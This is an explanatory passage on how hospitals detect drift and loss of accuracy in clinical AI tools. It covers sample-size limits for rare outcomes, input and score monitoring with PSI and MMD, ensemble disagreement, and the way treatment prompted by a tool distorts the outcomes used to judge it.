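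Farran ran 10,000 trials on artificial data, each with 2,500 cases before a change and 2,500 after it. The monitor detected changes about as often as the best of seven standard detectors, but took much longer when the change affected only part of the range of inputs. In a hospital, that would correspond to drift in one group of patients. The guarantee also assumes that calibration is steady when nothing is wrong. In hospitals, calibration may vary with the seasons, and the accuracy of the veterans' pneumonia model rose and fell over the year even though the model took the month of surgery into account.

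### Why rare outcomes are hard

A hospital can tell that a tool is missing more cases of a condition only by checking its results for patients who have it. In breast screening, about eight women in 1,000 have cancer, so a service can process thousands of mammograms and still know little about what share of cancers its AI detects.

Suppose an AI normally detects 90% of cancers, and the service wants an 80% chance of noticing if that falls to 80%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. If it knows the baseline precisely, the number of cancers it needs is approximately

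n = [1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1) + 0.84 × √(0.8 × 0.2)]² / (0.9 − 0.8)² ≈ 86

A sample containing 86 cancers requires about 10,750 mammograms, assuming eight cancers per 1,000 women and one mammogram per woman. A service that screens 20,000 women a year would take more than six months to perform that many. If the service also has to estimate its baseline from a limited local sample, it needs about 200 cancers both before and after the change, or roughly 25,000 mammograms in each period.

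A fall in specificity from 90% to 80% is far easier to notice. Detecting it takes results from 86 women without cancer, and the same service would screen that many in little more than a day. Real recall rates are noisier than this suggests, and they varied widely from week to week in the London test of Google's system. A hospital can therefore learn quickly that its AI is giving more false alarms and still not know whether it is missing more cancers.

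A CUSUM shortens the wait only modestly. If sensitivity falls from 90% to 80%, the share of cancers missed rises from 10% to 20%, so the earlier table applies, with each cancer counting as one output. With a limit of 4, the alarm would sound after an average of 75 cancers, or about 9,400 mammograms.

Small hospitals also have this problem with much more common conditions. Davis and colleagues note that these hospitals' monthly figures can vary so much that real drift is hard to separate from noise, and suggest that hospitals might pool their data through existing health information exchanges. Pooling would supply more cases, but it can also hide a fault that affects only some sites, as happened with the Aberdeen scanners.

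### Monitoring groups of patients

Suppose the AI's sensitivity falls from 90% to 80% only in a group that makes up a tenth of the women and has the same cancer rate as the rest. The service still needs 86 cancers from that group to detect the fall, so it has to screen about 107,500 women in total, which takes more than five years at 20,000 women a year.

Monitoring only overall sensitivity would be even slower, because the fall from 90% to 89% would take about 7,250 cancers, or roughly 900,000 mammograms, to detect. Monitoring each group separately is therefore worthwhile, though slow. But a service that tests ten groups, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, has about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm per round, so it may need stricter limits or a second check before it acts.

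Even a national health system can have too few patients in some groups to measure a model's accuracy precisely. In the study by Davis, Dorn and colleagues, 91% of the patients were men. Women had about 3,700 operations per quarter, which means at most 37 deaths at the overall death rate of 1%. In the first test of the death model, its sensitivity was 8.6 percentage points higher for women than for men, but the confidence interval ran from 22.5 points lower to 21.5 points higher. The researchers could compare only Black and White patients because there were too few patients from other racial groups.

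Some changes did not show in the overall figures. The pneumonia model's accuracy declined for both Black and White patients, but faster for Black patients. Recalibrating the model on the whole population improved its accuracy in both groups but did not close the gap.

A hospital should look at each group's own figures as well as the gap between groups. The pneumonia model's calibration, for example, got worse for men and stayed stable for women, which narrowed the gap between them. Recalibration then helped men more than women and left a larger gap. Judged by the gap alone, the model would seem to have become fairer as it drifted and less fair after recalibration, even though the drift in calibration benefited neither group. The conclusion also depends on the measure, because the gap in accuracy between men and women widened over the same years.

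The accuracy of the veterans' risk score for hospital admission or death also fell unevenly. Ravi Parikh, one of the researchers who studied the score, told HMP Global Learning Network that the false positive rate among high-risk veterans receiving palliative care rose from 61% to 69%. Across all flagged veterans, the share of flags that proved wrong rose by four percentage points.

### Late and missing labels

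The sample-size calculation does not include the time it takes to discover missed cancers. Readmission within 30 days is much quicker to establish, but a hospital can still count too soon. If it calculates the readmission rate for patients discharged in June on 1 July, those who left in late June have had only a few days to return. The observed rate will be too low, and an accurate model will appear to overestimate the risk.

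Monitoring an earlier outcome in place of the one a model predicts can shorten the wait. *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care* (Andersen, Birk-Korch and colleagues, 2024) cites a proposal to count deaths within five days when monitoring a model that predicts 30-day mortality. This would give results 25 days sooner, but would miss a drop in accuracy that affected only predictions of later deaths.

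Hospitals never receive some outcome labels. LACE+ predicts readmission to any hospital, but Vanderbilt's records may not include readmissions elsewhere, so the ratio of observed to predicted readmissions can be too low. If more patients began to use another hospital, the ratio would fall further, which would look like drift. A treatment that prevents the predicted illness also changes the label.

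Missing labels distort accuracy estimates most when the tool influences who gets tested. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, the tool flagged 135, of whom 40 were ill, and missed ten others who were ill. If doctors test only the flagged patients, the hospital will know that 30% of alerts are correct, but it will find none of the ten missed cases and may conclude that sensitivity is 100%. It can avoid this by testing a random sample of the 865 patients without an alert. It would have to test about 86 of them to find one missed case, so the check is expensive, and it may be hard to justify if the test is invasive.

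### What hospitals and researchers use

Andersen and colleagues searched for every published method of monitoring clinical AI up to November 2023. They found 39 sources, none from before 2019. A third were opinion papers or narrative reviews, and another third were simulations. Only nine described a method that had been tested or introduced in clinical care, not counting silent runs.

Accuracy measures such as sensitivity and positive predictive value appeared in 27 sources, and measures of ranking, always including the AUC, appeared in 11. Only six covered calibration, even though it is often the first to worsen. Three covered differences between groups of patients, and only one of those reported monitoring them in practice. Few sources explained their choice of measure, and Andersen and colleagues suspect that many authors followed tradition.

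One source argued for dividing the positive predictive value (the share of alerts that are correct) by the share of patients who are ill, so that a change in how common the illness is would not look like a fault in the tool. In the 1,000-patient example, the positive predictive value falls from 30% to 14% as the illness becomes rarer, but the adjusted figure rises from about 6 to 7. However, the adjustment also hides the extra work for nurses, who still find that most alerts are wrong.

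The only official guideline in the review gave little detail on measures or statistics, and seemed to rest on the assumption that hospitals can easily obtain outcome labels. Most of the methods designed for clinical AI appeared in only one source and had not been independently tested. Newer evaluations have not yet filled that gap, because Davis, Dorn and colleagues used past records, and Farran and the FAMOS study relied on simulations.

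## Can drift be detected before outcomes are known?

A breast-screening service may wait years to learn which cancers its AI missed, but it has the images and scores within a day. Hospitals can monitor this unlabelled data for changes that might make a tool less accurate. They can look for missing or implausible inputs, compare current inputs or scores with those from an earlier period, or run several models on the same patients and count how often they disagree. These methods detect change but do not measure accuracy, so hospitals have to investigate an alarm to find out whether the tool has become less accurate.

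### Missing, implausible and outdated inputs

The easiest check is whether the data have arrived and make sense. If a new thermometer sends temperatures in Fahrenheit to a model that expects Celsius, a normal temperature appears as 98.6°C, and a rule that rejects impossible values catches the fault on the first patient. Daily counts of missing values would show that a laboratory feed had failed, and daily counts of each diagnosis code would show that an old code had stopped appearing.

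An input can also be plausible but out of date. Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025), in *A global log for medical AI*, describe this problem in BEACON, a model that warns of circulatory and respiratory failure in intensive care at the University Hospital of Bern. They logged 223,840 uses of the model on 212 patients. In the eight hours before a patient's circulation failed, the average predicted risk was 0.18 if the last blood test was less than two hours old, but only 0.01 if it was more than 22 hours old. The model seems to use a recent test as a sign that staff are worried, so it gives a low risk to patients who have not been tested recently. An earlier evaluation had found only a minor effect, but it excluded the periods when key measurements were missing.

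Noori and colleagues needed outcomes to discover this fault, but now that it is known, hospital staff can monitor it without outcomes by recording the age of the blood test used for each score.

### The population stability index

The distribution of an input can drift while every single value remains plausible. A common measure of such drift is the population stability index (PSI), which lenders use to check whether their borrowers have changed. An analyst sorts the values into ranges, called bins, and calculates

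PSI = Σ (q − p) ln(q / p)

where p is the share of patients in a bin during the baseline period, q is the share now, and Σ means adding up the results for all the bins. No bin can contribute a negative amount, because q − p and ln(q / p) always have the same sign. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) points out that the index is zero only if the two distributions match, and that swapping the two periods does not change it.

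The index works for scores as well as inputs. Suppose a hospital compares the risks that its tool predicts:

| Predicted risk | Baseline (p) | Now (q) | (q − p) ln(q / p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | 40% | 30% | 0.029 |
| 5% to 10% | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| 10% to 20% | 20% | 25% | 0.011 |
| Over 20% | 10% | 15% | 0.020 |
| PSI | | | 0.060 |

*A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) gives a widely used rule of thumb in which a PSI below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 means a small change, and anything higher means a substantial one. By that rule, the hospital has nothing to investigate, even though nurses now receive 50% more alerts if the tool raises one whenever the risk is over 20%. Under the stricter limits in *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling*, the same result would count as moderate drift.

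Both sets of limits ignore the number of patients. If nothing has changed, chance produces an average PSI of about (B − 1)(1/n + 1/m), where B is the number of bins and n and m are the numbers of patients in the two periods. With four bins and 100 patients in each period, this average is 0.06, the same as the result in the table. With 10,000 patients in each, it is 0.0006. The result in the table could therefore be due to chance in a small clinic, but in a large hospital it would almost certainly reflect a real change. The index also becomes infinite if a bin is empty in only one of the periods, as happens when a diagnosis code disappears.

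### A new blood test kit at Clalit

Clalit Health Services, an Israeli healthcare provider, caught a real shift by monitoring the inputs to one of its models. The model uses 48 inputs to predict which patients will need hospital admission within a year, so that nurses can follow up chronically ill people at high risk. In March 2023, Clalit switched to a new kit for measuring LDH, an enzyme that damaged tissue releases into the blood. The monitoring system flagged a shift in LDH values in mid-2023, and an investigation traced it to the kit.

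The shift grew over the next 18 months, probably because the model uses each patient's latest result and patients returned for tests at different times. Noori and colleagues estimated its effect by running the model on past data with and without a correction for the new kit. After 18 months, the predicted risk had moved by more than 0.1 percentage points for nearly 10% of patients, and by more than one point for about 1%.

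Changes that small would probably alter few decisions about which patients a nurse should see. The alarm correctly detected a shift in the blood test, but the shift did little damage to the predictions. A similar shift in an input with more weight in the model could have done much more.

### The share of patients a tool flags

Scores are useful to monitor because a change in an unimportant input barely affects them. The simplest figure to follow is the share of patients above the threshold. In Aberdeen, the scanner upgrade raised the mammography AI's recall rate from about 10% to about 30%. With "recalled" and "not recalled" as the two bins, the PSI is 0.27, a substantial change by the usual rule. The service could have detected this change within weeks, without waiting for any cancer diagnoses.

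However, a small shift in the scores can accompany a serious loss of accuracy. At the US cancer centre whose patients missed blood tests during the pandemic, the share of visits with a high-risk flag fell from 34.7% to 28.2%. The same two-bin calculation gives a PSI of just under 0.02, which counts as stable under both sets of limits. Over the same period, the share of deaths that the model failed to flag rose sharply.

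### Two-sample tests

A PSI for each input can miss a change in how the inputs combine. For example, the share of patients over 80 and the share having surgery might both stay the same while many more of the operations are on people over 80. A two-sample test can compare whole patient records from two groups and estimate whether chance could explain the difference.

A permutation test checks whether chance could plausibly explain a difference between two groups of patients. Suppose an analyst has the records of 1,000 patients from last year and 1,000 from this month, and calculates a single number for how different the two groups are. The analyst then mixes all 2,000 records, splits them at random into two new groups of 1,000, and calculates the number again. Repeating this many times shows how large a difference tends to arise by chance. If only 1% of the random splits produce a difference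 at least as large as the real one, the p-value is 0.01, and chance is an unlikely explanation.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is one way to calculate the difference. It relies on a formula, called a kernel, that rates the similarity of any two patients from 0 to 1. Then

MMD² = average similarity within the old group + average similarity within the new group − 2 × average similarity between the groups

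If nothing has changed, last year's patients resemble this month's as closely as patients within each group resemble one another, so all three averages are about equal and the result is close to zero. If the averages are 0.50 and 0.52 within the groups but only 0.45 between them, the result is 0.12. A kernel that rates almost all patients as nearly identical will miss real differences.

For X-rays and scans, researchers use a neural network to summarise each image as a list of numbers, then compare the summaries. Comparing individual pixels is of little use because a slight change in the patient's position alters most of them. One suitable network is an autoencoder, which learns to compress an image and then rebuild it from the compressed version.

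Another approach is to train a model to predict which period a visit came from. Williams and colleagues trained one on the emergency visits in Perth, and it distinguished visits in 2016 and 2017 from those in 2018 to 2023 with an AUC of 0.701, well above chance.

### Chest X-rays and Covid-19

Covid-19 gave researchers a natural test of these methods. In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) used 239,235 chest X-rays taken from 2016 to 2020 at a hospital system in Mississauga, Ontario, and an AI that looks for 14 findings, such as pneumonia. They used MMD to compare samples of 500 images from different months, representing each image by an autoencoder's summary combined with the AI's outputs. The test detected drift when Covid-19 arrived and again when the first wave ended, with some delay, but the AI's average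 AUC hardly changed.

The alarms may still have been correct. Covid-19 was not one of the 14 findings, so the steady AUC is weak evidence that the AI worked well for patients with the new disease. The outcome labels also came from software that extracts diagnoses from radiologists' reports, and the new disease might have affected that software too.

Kore and colleagues then created artificial drift in samples of 4,000 images by replacing some of them with images from one group of patients. The combined test detected the change when images from patients aged 18 to 35 replaced 5% of the sample, but images from patients over 65 had to replace 30%. The researchers could not explain the difference. Because of it, a hospital might detect a change affecting one age group much sooner than a similar change affecting another.

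Detection also depended on the number of images. With 4,000 images, the test detected an increase in male patients once they replaced 40% of the sample, but with 500 it missed the increase even at 50%. A small hospital may need months to take 4,000 X-rays, so the test might not warn it of drift very early.

Kore and colleagues also point out that drift can invalidate a hospital's accuracy checks. Suppose a tool is right for 90% of men and 80% of women, and 90% of the patients are men. Each month, the hospital checks the tool on 90 men and 10 women, and finds an accuracy of 89%. If the mix of patients reverses and the hospital keeps checking 90 men and 10 women, it will still find 89%, although the true figure is now 81%. If the hospital monitored the inputs, it would know to change its sample.

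### Seven hospitals in Toronto

A detected shift can also trigger retraining. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment*, using the records of 143,049 patients admitted to general medical wards at seven Toronto hospitals between 2010 and August 2020. Their model uses 91 inputs to predict each day whether a patient will die in hospital within two weeks. They looked for shifts by comparing the model's outputs for different groups of patients using maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of the difference between two distributions.

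At one hospital, the monitor detected changes in how often doctors ordered two blood tests, BNP (a marker of heart failure) and D-dimer (a marker of blood clots). It missed the change when two other hospitals adopted a more sensitive troponin test, which checks for heart damage. It also found no shift when the researchers pooled the patients from the pandemic, but it did find one in April 2020, during the first wave, when they analyzed the data in 14-day windows.

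The changes in BNP and D-dimer testing did some harm to the model's performance. Its AUC fell by 0.12 for patients with respiratory disease. However, the study's margins of error reflect variation between training runs, not the number of patients in each group, so the size of these losses is less certain than it appears.

Subasri and colleagues then replayed the period from March 2019 to August 2020 one day at a time, and updated the model whenever the monitor detected a shift. They got the best results by testing 1,000 encounters at a time, treating a p-value below 0.01 as a shift, and retraining the model on the previous 60 days of data. This worked better than retraining at fixed intervals. Detecting a shift doesn't require labels, but retraining can use only patients whose outcomes the hospital knows. The researchers chose the 60-day period partly to allow for the delay in obtaining those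 outcomes.

The size of the benefit is unclear. During the pandemic, the retrained model's AUC was reportedly 0.44 higher than that of a model left unchanged. AUC cannot exceed 1, so the unchanged model's would have been at most 0.56, barely better than chance. A drop that large is hard to reconcile with a pandemic shift that was detectable only in April 2020, so the figure may be an error.

### Disagreement among several models

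A hospital can also check a tool by giving the same scan to other models. Stanford HAI's *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (2026) explains that most ways of measuring a model's uncertainty require its training data or access to its internal workings, which hospitals rarely have for commercial products. Stanford's Ensemble Monitoring Model needs only the tool's answer. Fang, Johnston and colleagues trained five models of different designs to detect bleeding in the brain and ran them alongside an FDA-cleared commercial tool on 2,919 CT studies (*Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, 2025).

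| | Commercial tool right | Commercial tool wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All five models agreed with it | 1,479 | 138 |
| At least one disagreed | 848 | 454 |

The tool was right in 91% of cases when all five models agreed with it and in 65% when at least one did not, so disagreement is a useful warning. But in 138 of the tool's 592 errors (23%), all five models made the same mistake. Most of these scans showed either a very faint bleed or something that closely resembled one.

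The value of the warnings depends on how common bleeds are. Fang and colleagues flagged a "no bleed" result when all five models disagreed with it. Correcting the flagged errors would improve accuracy by a relative 3.4% if 30% of patients had a bleed, but by only 0.41% if 5% did. The false-alarm rates would be 1.1% and 1.4%, respectively. Radiologists in an outpatient clinic might reasonably decide the extra checking isn't worthwhile.

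The study tested the models as a check on individual scans. Fang and colleagues suggest that a hospital could also detect drift by tracking agreement between the models over days, weeks or months, but they did not test this. Agreement would fall if a new scanner caused errors in some of the models, but it could stay high if the scanner caused the same errors in all of them. This is a realistic possibility, since mammography systems from two companies recalled too many women on the same newer scanner. The method also needs labelled scans at the start to train the five models, whose performance kept improving up to about 10,000 training scans.

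### Inputs, outputs and readers in one system

*Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes a system that monitors an AI tool's inputs, outputs and users. "Federated" means that each hospital processes its own images and shares only summary results. The researchers simulated the system's use by running two commercial AI tools on old chest X-rays, 898 at one NHS trust and 564 at another. Some of the researchers work for Newton's Tree, the company behind the system.

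At the first trust, the system flagged 78 images as unusual. Most had a real problem, such as poor positioning or an implant that obscured the view. The number of flagged images is not evidence of drift, because the researchers calculated the limit from the same images so that just under a tenth would exceed it. The method would flag a similar share of almost any collection. It is better suited to finding poor images than to detecting change over time.

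The tools' outputs were stable for most findings. CUSUM charts signalled a change in three findings from one tool and one finding from the other, but the researchers ran many charts without adjusting for how many they ran, so some of these signals may be due to chance.

The researchers monitored use by asking four readers at each trust to accept or reject the AI's output on 180 X-rays, spread over ten sessions in three months. At the first trust, agreement with the AI showed no consistent trend. At the second, the fitted agreement rate rose from about 71% in the first session to 83% in the tenth, although no individual reader's change was large enough to cross a control limit.

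The AI software did not change and the X-rays came from a fixed set, so any real rise came from the readers. Without diagnoses, the study could not show whether they were accepting more of the AI's mistakes or rejecting fewer of its correct outputs. The readers at the first trust were experienced radiographers with time set aside for the sessions, while those at the second were trainee radiologists who did them alongside their clinical duties.

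The study has no input or output results for the second trust because the platform kept raw data for only 30 days, and the researchers extracted the trust's data after that. A hospital that wants to investigate slow drift has to keep its records for much longer.

### Monitoring as hypothesis testing

Dolin, Li and colleagues argue that hospitals should replace occasional manual checks with formal hypothesis tests (*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, 2025). They cite a review in which only 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools had a plan for surveillance after release.

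Under their proposal, a hospital first tests whether its data have changed since before the tool went live. If so, it tests whether the tool's performance has fallen by more than a tolerance, τ, that it chose in advance. The two hypotheses are

H₀: M₀ − M₁ ≤ τ

H₁: M₀ − M₁ > τ

where M₀ is the performance before the tool went live and M₁ is the performance now. Suppose a tool's sensitivity was 80% and the hospital tolerates a loss of five percentage points. A measured sensitivity of 73% among 100 ill patients could easily be chance, even if the true figure is still 75%. Among 2,000 ill patients, it would be good evidence that the loss exceeds the tolerance. The hospital would then look for the patients most affected and collect more labels from them.

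The tests' main advantage is that each has a known rate of false alarms under stated assumptions. A hospital, a manufacturer and a regulator can agree in advance on what counts as a failure, and anyone with the data can repeat the test. Dolin and colleagues contrast this with models that update continually, which need a steady supply of labels and are hard to audit because they keep changing. They also criticise methods related to Farran's betting monitor for assuming that the order of patients carries no information, which is often untrue in hospitals. A milder version of this objection applies to their own tests, which treat patients within each period as independent.

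Dolin and colleagues acknowledge that the proposal leaves important problems unsolved, including how to test performance with few labels and how to find the affected patients. Tests also become less sensitive as the number of inputs grows, so a hospital that compares whole records needs data from more patients.

### Alarms about harmless changes

The proposal sets a tolerance for lost performance but none for changes in the data. No two periods bring exactly the same patients, so a test for any difference will eventually find one if the hospital has enough data. If the share of patients over 65 rises from 40% to 41%, a test with 500 patients in each period would almost certainly miss the change. With 50,000 in each, the p-value would be about 0.001, even though the population stability index is only 0.0004. *Assessing the representativeness of large medical data using population stability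 index* describes the same problem in population studies, where standard tests on large datasets pick up differences that have no clinical meaning.

A large shift in a model's inputs does not always mean that its predictions have got worse. Williams and colleagues calculated the PSI of their hospital admission model's inputs in each quarter from 2018 to 2023. For the patient's main complaint, the PSI was above the usual alarm threshold of 0.25 in 23 of the 24 quarters, yet the model's AUC was slightly higher than in its training data. A hospital using that threshold would have had an alarm almost every quarter, even though the model still ranked patients well. The model's forecasts of bed numbers did get worse, so whether the shift mattered depends on what the hospital used the model for.

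Staff who investigate one alarm after another and find nothing wrong are likely to stop investigating, much as doctors came to ignore sepsis alerts. A hospital can reduce the number of alarms by focusing on the inputs that most affect the scores. It can also reduce the work each alarm requires. Kore and colleagues suggest responding to a detected shift by collecting labels and measuring performance again. A harmless shift then leads to a round of checking instead of an unnecessary retraining.

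### Changes that leave the inputs untouched

Some drift does not change the inputs. Suppose a model predicts pneumonia patients' risk of death using information available on arrival, and a new treatment then halves their death rate. The same kinds of patients still arrive, so the distribution of inputs, p(x), is unchanged. Because the model applies a fixed formula to those inputs, the distribution of its scores is also unchanged. Other fixed models would agree with it as often as before. But only 10% of patients given a 20% risk now die.

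This is pure concept drift, a change in p(y|x) alone, and no input monitor can detect it. The proposal from Dolin and colleagues includes a test for concept drift, but the test requires labels. Where real labels are scarce, they suggest substitutes such as billing codes or earlier outcomes, though these can also become unreliable over time.

In practice, concept drift often coincides with changes in the inputs, but those changes can be a misleading guide to whether outcomes will get better or worse. In the British and Irish heart surgery data, someone monitoring the inputs would have expected deaths to rise, but the death rate fell.

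Scores can reveal a change in how common an illness is, but only if the tool's accuracy is stable. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, the tool flags 80% of ill patients and 10% of well ones. If a fraction π of patients is ill, then

share flagged = 0.8π + 0.1(1 − π)

When the share of patients the tool flags drops from 13.5% to 11.4%, the formula's estimate of π drops from 5% to 2%. Black box shift estimation works on this principle, and Dolin and colleagues recommend it for judging how much an outcome's frequency has changed.

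However, the share flagged would also drop to 11.4% if 5% of patients were still ill and the tool's sensitivity had fallen from 80% to 38%. Both cases produce the same number of alerts, but for every 1,000 patients, the tool misses four who are ill in the first case and 31 in the second. To tell which has happened, the hospital has to find out how many of its patients were ill.

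## How can a tool be judged when it changes the outcomes it predicts?

If a tool prompts treatment, patients' outcomes depend partly on the tool, so those outcomes are no longer an independent check on its predictions. Suppose a tool flags 100 patients, of whom 60 would deteriorate without treatment. Staff treat all 100, and the treatment prevents deterioration in half of those 60, so 30 deteriorate. The share of correct alerts appears to fall from 60% to 30%, although the tool works as before.

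If the hospital has another 900 patients without an alert, and 40 of them deteriorate, the tool's sensitivity also appears to drop, from 60% to 43%, and its AUC from 0.78 to 0.68. A hospital that took its baseline from a silent run would see these declines as soon as it switched the alerts on.

If staff treat a fraction t of the flagged patients, regardless of their individual risk, and treatment prevents a fraction e of the cases, then

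observed share of correct alerts = true share × (1 − te)

A steady figure can therefore hide two problems at once. If the true share falls from 60% to 40% while staff come to treat only half of the flagged patients, the observed share stays at 30%. If staff stop responding altogether and the tool works as before, the observed share rises from 30% to 60%, so the tool appears to improve even though it no longer helps anyone.

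Researchers call this feedback performative prediction. It mainly affects predictions of events that treatment can prevent. An AI that reads mammograms cannot change whether a woman already has cancer, though it can affect who gets a biopsy. Most long studies of risk scores avoid the problem because they apply models to old records of patients whose care the models had not influenced.

### Predictions that bring about their own outcome

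Feedback can also make a tool look better than it is. Suppose a model predicts that 100 intensive-care patients will die, and 70 of them would die even with full treatment. Doctors withdraw life support from 60 of the 100, without regard to their individual chances, and all 60 die. Of the other 40, 28 die. The share of correct predictions rises from 70% to 88% because 18 patients died who would have lived with full treatment.

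*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) shows when a model can be both self-fulfilling and harmful. The paper defines a model as self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises once doctors act on its predictions, and as harmful if a group of patients does worse than before the model was used.

Their main example is a clinic that wants to spare some dying cancer patients the side effects of radiotherapy. It uses a model to predict six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing, and treats only the patients likely to live longest. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the clinic withholds radiotherapy from the patients it would help. Suppose there are 100 patients with each kind of tumour. When the clinic treated everyone, 60 patients with slow-growing tumours and 40 with fast-growing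 ones survived six months. Under the new policy, 60 with slow-growing tumours still survive, but only 20 with fast-growing ones do. The model's AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 even though 20 more patients have died.

The formal results cover a deliberately simple case, with one yes-or-no patient characteristic and a hospital that previously treated either everybody or nobody. In that case, the meaning of a change in AUC depends on the old and new treatment policies:

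| Old policy | New policy | AUC rises | AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat nobody | Treat high-risk patients | Harm | Benefit |
| Treat everybody | Treat only high-risk patients | Benefit | Harm |
| Treat nobody | Treat patients with a good outlook | Benefit | Harm |
| Treat everybody | Treat only patients with a good outlook | Harm | Benefit |

The 100 flagged patients at the start of this section belong in the first row, where the AUC falls because the treatment works. Withdrawing the tool because its AUC fell would hurt patients.

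Stable calibration can also mislead, because it is not evidence that a tool meant to guide treatment is helping. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in the same simple case, a model that is perfectly calibrated both before and after doctors start using it has made no difference to outcomes. Either the doctors treat patients as they did before, or the change in treatment has no effect. This concern doesn't apply to a tool with another purpose, such as forecasting bed numbers, and a small benefit might disturb calibration too little for a hospital to notice.

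Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that successful alerts could have lowered the AUC of Epic's sepsis model at Michigan, where it performed poorly. This effect probably explains little of the poor result, because most of the patients the model correctly flagged had already received timely antibiotics.

An alert can also affect how a hospital records the outcome. If a sepsis alert prompts staff to order cultures and antibiotics, those orders help the patient meet the usual research definition of sepsis, so the alert is more likely to count as correct.

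### Retraining on altered records

A model trained on treated patients can underestimate the risk of patients who did well because they were treated. Van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Risk Assessment*, describe a model that predicted deaths among patients in hospital with pneumonia, so that doctors could treat low-risk patients at home. It rated patients with asthma as low-risk, probably because they had received intensive hospital care. Sending them home would have removed that care.

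Once a hospital acts on a model's predictions, its records fill up with patients whose treatment prevented the predicted outcome. Lenert, Matheny and Walsh argued in a 2019 paper that this makes prognostic models "victims of their own success". The better a model and the treatment it prompts, the more the new records understate the risk patients would face without treatment. Davis and colleagues, including Matheny and Walsh, later warned that updating a model with such records may remove useful signals from it.

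In the opening example, a retrained model would learn that the flagged patients have a 30% risk, although their risk without treatment is 60%. If the threshold is 40%, the alerts stop and 60 of the 100 patients deteriorate. The next round of retraining might restore the alerts, and the cycle would start again.

A model's predictions can also be accurate while patients get too little treatment. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) describes a patient whose risk is 50% without treatment and 10% with full treatment. If doctors match the strength of treatment to the predicted risk, the score might settle at 30%. That prompts a milder treatment, which leaves the patient's actual risk at 30%. The prediction is accurate, but full treatment would have reduced the risk to 10%.

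Vaid and colleagues (2023), in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models*, used 130,000 intensive-care admissions in New York and Boston to simulate the damage that can follow when doctors act on a model's predictions. Their models predicted death and acute kidney injury within five days of admission. They varied how often doctors followed the predictions and how well the resulting treatment worked, and measured specificity at the threshold where each model caught 90% of cases.

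| Simulated situation | Effect |
|---|---|
| The hospital uses a death model, then retrains it once | Specificity falls by 9% to 39% |
| The hospital builds a death model after using a kidney model | Specificity falls by 8% to 15% |
| The hospital uses both models at once | Each reduces the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28% |

In the second situation, one model can spoil the data used to train another. Preventing kidney injury also prevents some of the deaths that would have followed it. A new model trained on those records to predict death will underestimate the danger of early signs of kidney trouble, because some patients who had them survived thanks to treatment. In the third situation, treatment prompted by one model makes the other's prediction out of date. Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* explains that the second prediction would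 need fresh data, which can be expensive or impractical to collect.

The simulation shows that ordinary retraining can do serious damage, but not how much it does in a real hospital. The ranges are wide because the result depends on how doctors respond and how well treatment works, and hospitals rarely know either in advance. If staff ignore most alerts, the tool changes few outcomes and so does little to distort the records.

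Vaid and colleagues found that no method of updating models worked in every case. They recommend that hospitals record which patients' care a prediction has influenced. They also advise simulating an update at each hospital before making it, according to I.M. Matters' *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023). A log can record that a doctor saw a score, but not whether the doctor would have given the same treatment anyway. Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*, consider this a basic limit on attempts to subtract a model's influence from the records.

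### Monitoring only untreated patients

A silent run avoids the feedback because nobody acts on the scores. The main assumption is that care during the run resembles care later on. A silent run before launch provides a baseline unaffected by the tool, but repeating it afterwards would mean switching off the alerts for everyone. If an old version is still prompting treatment during a silent run of a new one, the old alerts affect the outcomes used to test the new version.

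Another option is to keep the alerts on and look only at flagged patients who went untreated. But staff choose whom to treat, so the untreated patients may differ from the rest. Suppose 50 of 100 flagged patients have low blood pressure, and staff treat 80% of those 50 but only 40% of the others. The untreated group would then include 10 patients with low blood pressure and 30 without it.

| | Low blood pressure | Normal blood pressure | Total |
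|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Would deteriorate without treatment | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| Left untreated | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Untreated and deteriorated | 9 | 9 | 18 |

Of the 40 untreated patients, 18 (45%) deteriorated. This is lower than the tool's true figure of 60% because staff had treated most of the sickest patients.

In *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022) identify two conditions, either of which makes this kind of monitoring valid for measures such as calibration, which are calculated among patients with a given predicted risk. The conditions do not apply to the AUC or the overall error rate.

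One condition is that the decision to treat is unrelated to what would happen without treatment, among patients with the same predicted risk and other recorded characteristics. The hospital in the example could meet this condition by looking at each blood-pressure group separately. The untreated patients in each group then give the correct rates, 90% and 30%.

This condition fails when the reasons for treatment aren't recorded. Van Geloven and colleagues describe a New Zealand model that puts a 75-year-old woman's five-year risk of cardiovascular disease at 15% if she takes blood-pressure medication and 11% if she does not. People who take the medication are more likely to have a history of high blood pressure, which the model doesn't include, so the medication itself is unlikely to be the cause of the higher risk.

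The other condition allows unrecorded reasons, as long as the resulting bias stays constant. If untreated patients always deteriorate 15 percentage points less often than all flagged patients would without treatment, a fall from 45% to 35% still reflects a real fall of ten points. But this bias can change as staff gain experience with a tool. If staff began to trust the alerts more than their own judgement and treated 60% of both blood-pressure groups, the rate among untreated patients would rise from 45% to 60% without any change in the tool. Such a change is plausible because clinicians' responses to TREWS, a sepsis warning system, depended on their earlier experience with its alerts, according to a study cited by Feng and colleagues.

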